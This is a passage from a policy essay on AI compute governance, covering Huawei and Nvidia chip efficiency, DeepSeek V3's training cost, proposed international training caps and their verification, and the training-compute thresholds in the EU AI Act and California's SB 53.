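| Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 13,000 | 42,000 |
| Power for that run | 27 MW | 62 MW |

The Huawei system is faster, but it uses 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much energy per operation. This hardly matters for one large training run. The additional 35 megawatts would use 84 gigawatt-hours over 100 days, which would cost about $13 million at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* likewise suggests that the system's power use may be acceptable in China but would be a serious drawback where energy is expensive.

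Cheap electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Huawei produces about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, gets too few working chips from its production lines, and US controls restrict the supply of advanced memory (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified memory as the bottleneck.

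Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). In September it shelved plans to sell the chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded what it could supply (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

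Power could become a constraint even in China if the efficiency gap widens. Huawei's chips need 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 for the same performance. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. If Huawei's efficiency stayed the same, matching a one-gigawatt Rubin site would take about 12 gigawatts. This is a worst case, because Nvidia's advertised gains usually exceed what large training runs achieve and Huawei is also improving.

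Forecasts of the gap in speed are similarly uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* found that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projected that the ratio would reach 17 by 2027. Huawei has since brought its plans forward, so 17 may be too high. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because the controls affect what it most needs to expand production.

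### DeepSeek's $5.6 million model

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. V3 came close to GPT-4o on many tests, and DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training it at $5.6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors worried that AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought.

The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 covers 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out wages and the price of the hardware. The run used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $53 million at $26,000 each. DeepSeek later published a figure of $294,000 for R1, which covers only the additional training on top of V3.

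The computing behind DeepSeek's V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million if the final run took the same share of research computing as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax (10 to 23 percent). SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, so it was much better equipped than one would expect from the final run's $5.6 million cost.

Critics of export controls see DeepSeek's V3 as proof that the controls fail. They argue that a Chinese company nearly matched the leaders with restricted chips, and that scarcity may have pushed it to develop more efficient methods. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company loses sales because of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs.

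The figures support Amodei on this point. V3 took about a sixth of the training compute that GPT-4 had used 21 months earlier. That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, close to the slower estimates of progress in training efficiency. The true rate is somewhat higher because V3 was the better model, but it may still be normal. On this reading, V3 is an example of the access effect.

V3 is also a poor test of the controls now in force. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 controls, giving it the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but slower links to other chips. DeepSeek wrote software that reduced the effect of the slower links. BIS stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023, but chips that had already arrived could still be used for training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

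A control meant to permanently keep GPT-4's abilities out of China would have failed. DeepSeek-V3 is much weaker evidence about whether controls can keep China's total computing power below that of the United States, or about what Chinese developers would have built with more chips.

### Chinese models and computing shortages in 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of about two months on one index suggests that Chinese developers are still close behind the leaders, but they describe computing power as a serious constraint. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model's general knowledge was narrower because it was trained with less compute than leading closed models.

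Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading US developers within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Huawei's inability to meet demand for its chips suggests that the shortage is real, although developers have reasons to blame their hardware. US companies are short of computing power too, so export controls cannot be the only cause.

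The chip shortage affects research and serving customers more than final training runs. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which 2,500 Ascend 910Cs could perform in 100 days. A company can find that many chips even in a tight market, but has much more trouble finding enough to run the earlier experiments and then serve the model to customers.

Better training methods do not remove this disadvantage if every developer benefits from them equally. Chinese companies stay close to the leaders partly by importing, renting or smuggling foreign chips, and partly through distillation, which chip controls do little to prevent.

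### Training caps in proposed agreements

Export controls don't limit what US developers can train. Several groups worried about catastrophic risks want an international agreement that would bind all states. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set numerical limits: a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a "pause button" that Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

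| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters prohibited above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
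| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

Scher and colleagues also prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP, since a developer could otherwise take an existing model and improve it.

The strictest cap would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4. The loosest would allow Grok 3, which took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The limits on clusters can restrict training more than the caps do. At 35 percent utilisation, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would allow needs about nine years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so in practice a one-year run would be limited to about 10^26 FLOP. The largest cluster Aguirre would allow could reach his cap in about eleven months.

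### Why a fixed cap has to fall

Suppose a treaty prohibits training above 10^25 FLOP because the states that signed it believe a dangerous ability needs more compute than that. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, they must lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. If it falls tenfold each year, they must lower the cap to 10^22 FLOP. Otherwise, a developer could build a model with that ability without breaking the treaty.

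Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the cap. The panel would track how models perform on a broad set of tests and lower the cap when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. They recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The margin would also have to cover a delay, since the panel can't measure an efficiency improvement until someone has trained a model that uses it. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, a cap revised annually could be ten times too high by the next revision.

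Each reduction in the threshold also affects more people. A run of 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins in the draft by Scher and colleagues, takes about 8,000 hours on a single H100. At $2 an hour, that costs $16,000, which many university laboratories can afford. Inspectors who once monitored a few companies would have to monitor thousands of organisations, most of them doing harmless work.

### Restrictions on efficiency research

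A treaty could instead try to slow the fall in computing requirements. Barnett, who bases his analysis on the draft by Scher and colleagues, thinks states would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. He would restrict work that increases general abilities or allows training across many sites, which could make training harder to detect. States might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that a government would find it difficult to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed.

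Such restrictions would be hard to verify. A research project can consist of a few people and a modest number of chips, so it leaves much less physical evidence than a large training run. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too. Barnett concedes all of this, and he also expects restrictions on people to become much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

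There are objections even if verification works. The methods that make a dangerous model cheaper to train also reduce the cost and energy use of harmless ones, so restricting them would deny small developers and universities some of that benefit. A government with the power to interview scientists about unpublished ideas could use it for other purposes. One leak of a restricted method could also undo years of enforcement.

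A training cap might make some of these restrictions unnecessary, because it would also prevent the large experiments needed to find improvements that depend on scale. It would do less to stop improvements that come from better data or from methods that already work in small models.

### When limits would stop working

A treaty has to keep monitored chips from doing prohibited work, bring new chips under monitoring and find undeclared existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared chips would be the first of these tasks to fail as caps are lowered. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings. A deliberately concealed facility might escape notice even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence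 agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

These sizes make it possible to estimate how long a limit might last. At 35 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If training a model with a dangerous ability took 10^27 FLOP today, a developer would need to run about 91,000 H100s for a year. The table gives the time until a smaller cluster could train a model with the same ability in a year.

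| Cluster | If the compute needed falls 3× a year | If it falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 1,000 H100s | 4.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 100 H100s | 6.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 H100s | 7.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 H100 | 10.4 years | 5.0 years |

On these assumptions, satellites would stop being a reliable check within one to two years. These estimates may be too short under an effective treaty, because caps and research restrictions would slow progress. They are too long if the ability needs less than 10^27 FLOP. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which about 9,000 H100s could perform in a year. If states decided that such models were too dangerous to train, they already could not rely on satellites to find the clusters.

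Tracking chips from the few factories that make them is more robust, because inspectors can follow each chip however small the prohibited cluster becomes. But it does not locate chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular owners. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Nobody is likely to have all of these in one place, but a tenth of them would be enough for the 10^27 FLOP run.

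Some of the technology for monitoring declared chips does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that on-chip meters that count FLOP would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the computing power needed fell threefold each year, the cluster in the example would shrink in that time from 91,000 H100s to between 14 and 220. Until the meters are ready, inspectors would have to use cameras, visits and records of what the chips ran, or states could switch the chips off.

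Barnett's August 2026 argument for acting early depends on which of these losses governments could reverse. A government can repair a subverted monitoring system, but it would struggle to recover widely scattered chips and can hardly make researchers forget an efficient training method. If a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model, other states cannot verify that it has deleted every copy, so they would have to monitor the much smaller clusters that can run the model.

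He adds that governments would get no clear warning that they had waited too long. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. So he wants governments to locate existing chips now, require location tracking on new ones, keep chip production concentrated and develop ways to tell training from inference. These steps would not commit anyone to a halt, and he considers their present burden relatively small.

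That last judgement is open to dispute. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent from large cloud companies instead, which would make chips easier to track but give those companies more power over everyone else. The argument for keeping the option open is also weaker if the great powers would never agree to use it. Barnett acknowledges that leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted them for nuclear weapons despite deep distrust.

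Export controls may make an international limit on computing power harder to enforce. They limit how many chips China can obtain, but they also give it a strong reason to build a supply chain that other countries cannot monitor. Smuggling adds chips whose location is unknown. A treaty would require China to declare its chips and open its factories to inspectors, after the United States had spent years trying to restrict both.

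## Legal thresholds based on training computation

The compute thresholds in enacted law are much milder than a treaty cap, which would forbid training above a certain size. A developer that crosses a threshold may continue but takes on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting to a regulator. The threshold selects models for scrutiny, which is meant to establish whether they are dangerous, so a badly placed threshold does less harm than a badly placed cap. But a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as AI develops, because growing budgets bring more models above it, including unremarkable ones, and better training methods let capable models stay below it.

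### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training computation, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Systemic risks include risks to safety and fundamental rights and, as the European Commission explains, loss of control over the model. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

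The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower, indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for classifying a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. The Commission arrived at 10^23 by estimating the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Because the threshold is only indicative, a model can exceed it without being general-purpose. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

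In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any training run that used more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the model and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California adopted the 10^26 figure that September in SB 53. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model above the threshold, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The largest developers, which the law identifies by revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same 10^26 figure and take effect at the start of 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident,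 and Illinois also requires independent audits.

| | EU AI Act | US order 14110 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | Duty to report to the government | Model counts as a "frontier model" |
| Later changes to a model | The developer's own changes count towards the total; another company becomes responsible if it uses more than a third of the original training compute | Not specified | The developer's own later training counts towards the total |
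| Who may change the number | The Commission | The Secretary of Commerce | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state agency |

Unlike the American laws, the AI Act bases its legal test on capability. A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet that test. The provider may try to rebut the presumption with actual or forecast benchmark results, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safety measures, because a model with good safeguards still has the capabilities that made them necessary.

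The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It lists test results, the number of users and the tools a model can use among the possible grounds. SB 53 has no comparable procedure for including models below its threshold or exempting models above it, so a mistake in setting the threshold matters more in California than in the EU.

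Both approaches depend on the developer knowing its total training compute early. Under the AI Act, a provider must estimate this before the main pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

### What goes into the total

Training involves many kinds of computation, so regulators have to decide which ones count. The general rule in the Commission's guidelines is to count all computation that contributes to the finished model's capabilities.

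| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | Training the teacher model in distillation |
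| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Research and failed experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. Every operation counts equally, whether the chip used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

The last exclusion is large because most development computing is used for work other than final training runs, much of it experiments. Leaving experiments out makes sense if the total is meant to indicate what one model can do, but it also lets a developer spend heavily on making training more efficient and end up with a smaller regulatory total.

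The provider's estimate of training compute has to be accurate to within 30 percent. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls by 30 percent in about four months. Over the life of a law, measurement errors therefore matter much less than changes in what a given amount of training compute can produce.

SB 53 is less detailed. It counts operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The text does not make clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must also count the operations used to train the original.

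The European Commission says that a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same extra data takes more computation when the model is larger.

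The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and that the rule is mainly meant for the future. Turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took $294,000 of training, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5 percent of the computation used to train V3. The one-third rule would not have applied because DeepSeek was modifying its own model, but the training greatly improved the model's mathematics and programming. A computation threshold is based on the assumption that small additions of computation make small differences, and reinforcement learning has made that assumption unreliable.

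### Powers to update the thresholds

Because the training-compute threshold can go out of date, Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission adjust details of a law without passing a new one, though the European Parliament and the member states can object. The article gives algorithmic improvements and greater hardware efficiency as examples of developments that might require a change.

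Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware lets more companies afford a given number of FLOP, which is a reason to raise it. The article offers no guidance on which should prevail beyond its reference to the state of the art. Since "high-impact capabilities" are those of the most advanced models, the text seems to support a threshold that changes as those models do. The Commission also takes the view that the required level of capability should change over time.

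The Commission had not used this power by the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve local companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission still had not committed to a change.

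A delay in changing the threshold is understandable, because a company planning a training run wants to know which rules will apply when it finishes. Raising the threshold would free some providers from duties they have just begun to carry out, and lowering it would cover companies that had reason to think they were exempt.

California's procedure is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can change the threshold, by amending the law, so even a prompt recommendation might take a year or more to have any effect. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report California's governor had requested, wanted a mechanism that could replace the metric as well as adjust its value. The annual review could recommend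 a different metric, since it covers the definitions as a whole.

### Too many models above the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 models from twelve developers that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The models include Mistral Large and one from the oil company Aramco, as well as the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI puts only two above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The list seems to stop in mid-2025, so today's totals must be higher. The counts are also uncertain because developers publish so little. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list, and where it inferred training compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known cases.

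*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how quickly the number of models above these thresholds will grow. It assumes that the computing power used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers will use 40 percent of it to train the models they release, falling to 30 percent from 2027 onward. It then divides this computation among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

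| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of new models above each threshold also rises each year, so a regulator that hires enough staff for this year's models will have too few next year. The forecast uses data only on notable models, so its medians are more likely to be too low than too high, especially well below the frontier. However, some of these models will never be on sale in Europe, and the forecast assumes that final training runs will keep growing. That assumption looks weaker now that most new Claude models stay below 10^26 FLOP, so the forecast for the higher threshold may well be too high.

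Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued for compute thresholds partly because they would affect very few companies. He expected only a handful to be capable of frontier training runs, once or twice a year each, and thought compliance would cost them a small fraction of their development spending. He also assumed the threshold would rise. With the threshold fixed, his argument becomes less convincing each year. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million hours on H100 chips, which costs around $16 million at $2 an hour. Risk assessment and outside testing that would add little to the cost of a $500 million training run could be a serious expense for a company that spends $16 million.

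The right to contest the classification helps a little. A company whose model is well behind the frontier has a good argument, and the Commission takes into account how far a model is above the threshold. But the company still has to write a submission for the Commission to assess. With 165 models above the threshold, regulators could spend a good deal of their time confirming that models are well behind the frontier.

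### Capable models below the threshold

Raising the number would reduce that burden, but it would make the second problem worse. If the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to fall from one level to another is:

months = 12 × log(compute needed now ÷ threshold) ÷ log *g*

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The second column below shows how long it would take before a developer could produce an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today without crossing that threshold. The third column applies the same rates to the past. It shows how much compute would now be enough for an ability that needed 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when EU negotiators settled on the threshold.

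| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | What needed 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 needs now |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10× | 12 months | 10^22 FLOP |
| 60× | 7 months | 5 × 10^19 FLOP |

The last figure cannot be right. Training a model with 5 × 10^19 FLOP takes about 40 hours on a single H100 and costs about $80, and nobody can reproduce a leading 2023 model for that amount. Whatever the 60-fold estimate measured, the rate cannot have held for three years, so the seven-month figure is best treated as an extreme case.

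A more useful comparison is Magic's efficient training run, which used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model is almost certainly better than anything trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, which implies that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen at least fourfold a year. This evidence covers only pretraining, and Magic's methods are not available to everyone, but it suggests that a tenfold margin will last about two years at most against a skilled developer.

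To keep covering the abilities it covered in December 2023, the EU would therefore have to lower its systemic-risk threshold to between 10^22 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP, as steep a reduction as a treaty would have to make to its cap. The upper figure is only four times the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all, and the lower figure is below that threshold. So a compute threshold cannot track a fixed level of ability for long, even if officials update it diligently.

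Outside estimates put the training computation of GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Yet GLM-4.7 scores well above GPT-4, which is over the threshold, and Kimi K2.5 nearly matches GPT-5. If the estimates are right, European law does not presume that either Chinese model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate each one individually for it to be classified that way.

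The EU's threshold can fairly be defended on the grounds that it is there to identify leaders, and that GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 were followers. As long as more computation makes a better model, the most capable models should be among those that took the most. This defence works less well for California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic says that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26. If Anthropic's figures follow the same counting rules as SB 53, those models are not "frontier models" under Californian law, and the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model does not cover them. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of another, larger model, and it may publish the same information voluntarily. But the law was meant to cover the most capable models, and it would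 be missing some of them within a year of taking effect.

### Abilities that training compute does not reflect

A developer can use computation in several ways, and some add more ability per FLOP than others. The calculation above leaves out these differences by treating training compute as a uniform quantity that gradually becomes more productive.

Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning towards a model's total training compute, but an operation used for reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than one used for pretraining. On some benchmarks, the first reasoning models improved by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. California's threshold is also ten times the EU's, so two models with the same total can differ in ability as much as if one had been trained at each threshold. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder for outsiders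 to check a developer's figures. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because those scores depend partly on how much computation the model uses when it answers.

Distillation causes a different problem, because the student model's computation total leaves out the teacher's training. A reasonable argument for this exclusion is that counting the teacher's training would put every small student of a frontier model over the threshold, including ones that run on a phone and can do very little harm. As a compromise, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled versions of frontier models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

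*Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI after training, finds that the AI Act's threshold and the American order both attach duties to training compute and do not mention inference. Yet a model can solve problems in an hour that it would fail to solve in ten seconds. Software that gives a model tools, a memory and the ability to check its own work has a similar effect. One trained model therefore has a single FLOP total but a range of abilities, depending on who uses it and how much they are willing to spend.

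In his 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord distinguished between computation that a deployed model uses to answer and computation used to generate material for further training. If progress came mainly from the first kind, he argued, it would undermine regulation by training compute, because the most capable systems would no longer be the ones with the largest training runs. The consequences of the second kind are harder to predict. Under the EU's rules, at least some of it counts towards the training total, because providers include the computation used to generate private synthetic data.

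Regulators cannot fix a threshold based on training computation by adding the computation used for inference. A model that answers simple questions for a billion people uses far more computation than the same model with a thousand users, but it is no more dangerous. Ability depends on how much computation the model uses for each task, and the customer often decides that amount.

Once a model has been classified as posing systemic risk, the AI Act partly makes up for leaving inference out of its compute threshold. The provider must keep assessing the model throughout its life, so it should notice if longer reasoning or new tools make the model more dangerous. Providers of unclassified models have no such duty. The omission therefore matters most for models just below the threshold, where the only remaining safeguard is the Commission's power to designate them as systemic-risk models.

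### How much a first filter has to get right

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calling them shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because small models regularly outperform larger ones and better data or post-training techniques can raise performance without much extra compute. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, so she saw little scientific basis for a number like 10^26. *Beyond Training* cites her to support its point about inference. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk.

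Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, as a way for regulators to pick out a few models for a closer look. They argued that training compute suits this purpose better than the alternatives because it correlates with ability, a developer can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. They agreed that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, and they wanted regulators to use evaluations and risk assessments, not a FLOP count alone, to decide what a developer must do about a selected model.

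The two papers disagree more about the purpose of a threshold than about the facts. Hooker's evidence shows that compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler can accept this because they treat the threshold as a filter, which only has to miss few dangerous models and not select too many harmless ones. The European Commission takes much the same position. It describes compute as an imperfect proxy but the most suitable criterion at present, and it may add benchmarks later.

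Heim and Koessler's account of how the AI Act is designed is the more convincing one. The 10^25 threshold leads to notification and testing, a provider can contest it, and the Commission can add models that it misses. But missing a dangerous model is a more serious failure than selecting a harmless one, because the harmless model wastes some of the regulator's time and the developer's money, while the dangerous one gets no evaluation unless somebody notices it in another way. Hooker's objections are strongest on this point, and the models of 2026 support them. Heim and Koessler also defended the thresholds on the condition that regulators update them and add other metrics, and neither the EU nor California has yet changed its number.

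Officials would not need to update a threshold that moves automatically. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 (90 percent interval 6 to 35), with no upward trend, so a regulator could plan for the number of models covered.

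A rule that set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would still depend on knowing the size of that run, which companies tend to keep secret, and one very large but inefficient run would raise the threshold for everyone. If Grok 3 were the largest, at the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP given in Epoch AI's list (another of its estimates is 3.5 × 10^26), the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25, which would include GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5. That may be acceptable to a regulator that wants to watch the biggest spenders. It would not help a regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability, because the threshold rises with the leaders' budgets while the compute needed for that ability falls.

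## Other ways to decide which developers and models are regulated

Most proposed replacements for a fixed compute threshold identify the leading developers more reliably, but few would cover a small company that cheaply matches last year's best model. Suppose such a company has $20 million in revenue and spends $50 million a year on research. It trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. At $2 per H100-hour, the final run costs about $10 million. The model is as capable as the best model from a year earlier but falls below both the EU and California compute thresholds.

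Whether a rule should cover a small company that matches what a leading developer achieved a year ago depends on the rule's purpose. If legislators want early warning of new dangers, they can exempt the company, because its model's abilities are not new. If they want to keep a particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, out of most hands, the company matters as much as the leader did, and more if it publishes the model's weights.

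Governments agree more on what to require of AI developers than on which developers to regulate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state and international rules for frontier AI have similar requirements, such as risk assessment and protection of model weights, but differ on what they govern.

### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would miss the small company. If that run is Grok 3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be almost eight times the compute the company used. Setting it at one hundredth would cover the company, but the threshold would then be less than half the EU's current figure, and the regulator would lose the short, stable list of models that makes a relative threshold attractive.

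When training efficiency improves equally for everyone, the ranking of developers by compute stays the same and the threshold keeps selecting the same ones. The threshold fails when a leader is much more efficient than its rivals. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning. Any of them that took less than 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP would escape the rule, while a weaker model that used more compute because its training was less efficient would still be covered. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, since the claim is only about "most" models.

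机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. If he is right, the size of a developer's largest run will be a poor measure of how it ranks among developers.

A foreign company may not have to tell the regulator how large its runs are, so the regulator might have to base a relative threshold on the largest run reported to it. The threshold might then be lower than intended, which is safer than it being too high. Developers would find a relative threshold easy to plan around because the size of the largest run on record can only rise, so a run that starts below the threshold will also end below it.

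### Tests of company size

California's SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same threshold. Officials can check revenue against audited accounts without AI expertise, and improvements in training efficiency have little effect on revenue.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much AI research a company does, however. A developer financed by investors can train large models before it has many customers, and the oil company Aramco, which has trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP, would meet the revenue test because of its oil sales. The state laws avoid the second problem by applying the revenue test only to companies that have also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The test therefore exempts small developers but doesn't compensate for the weaknesses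 of the compute threshold, since a company with billions in revenue is still exempt if all its models stay below 10^26 FLOP.

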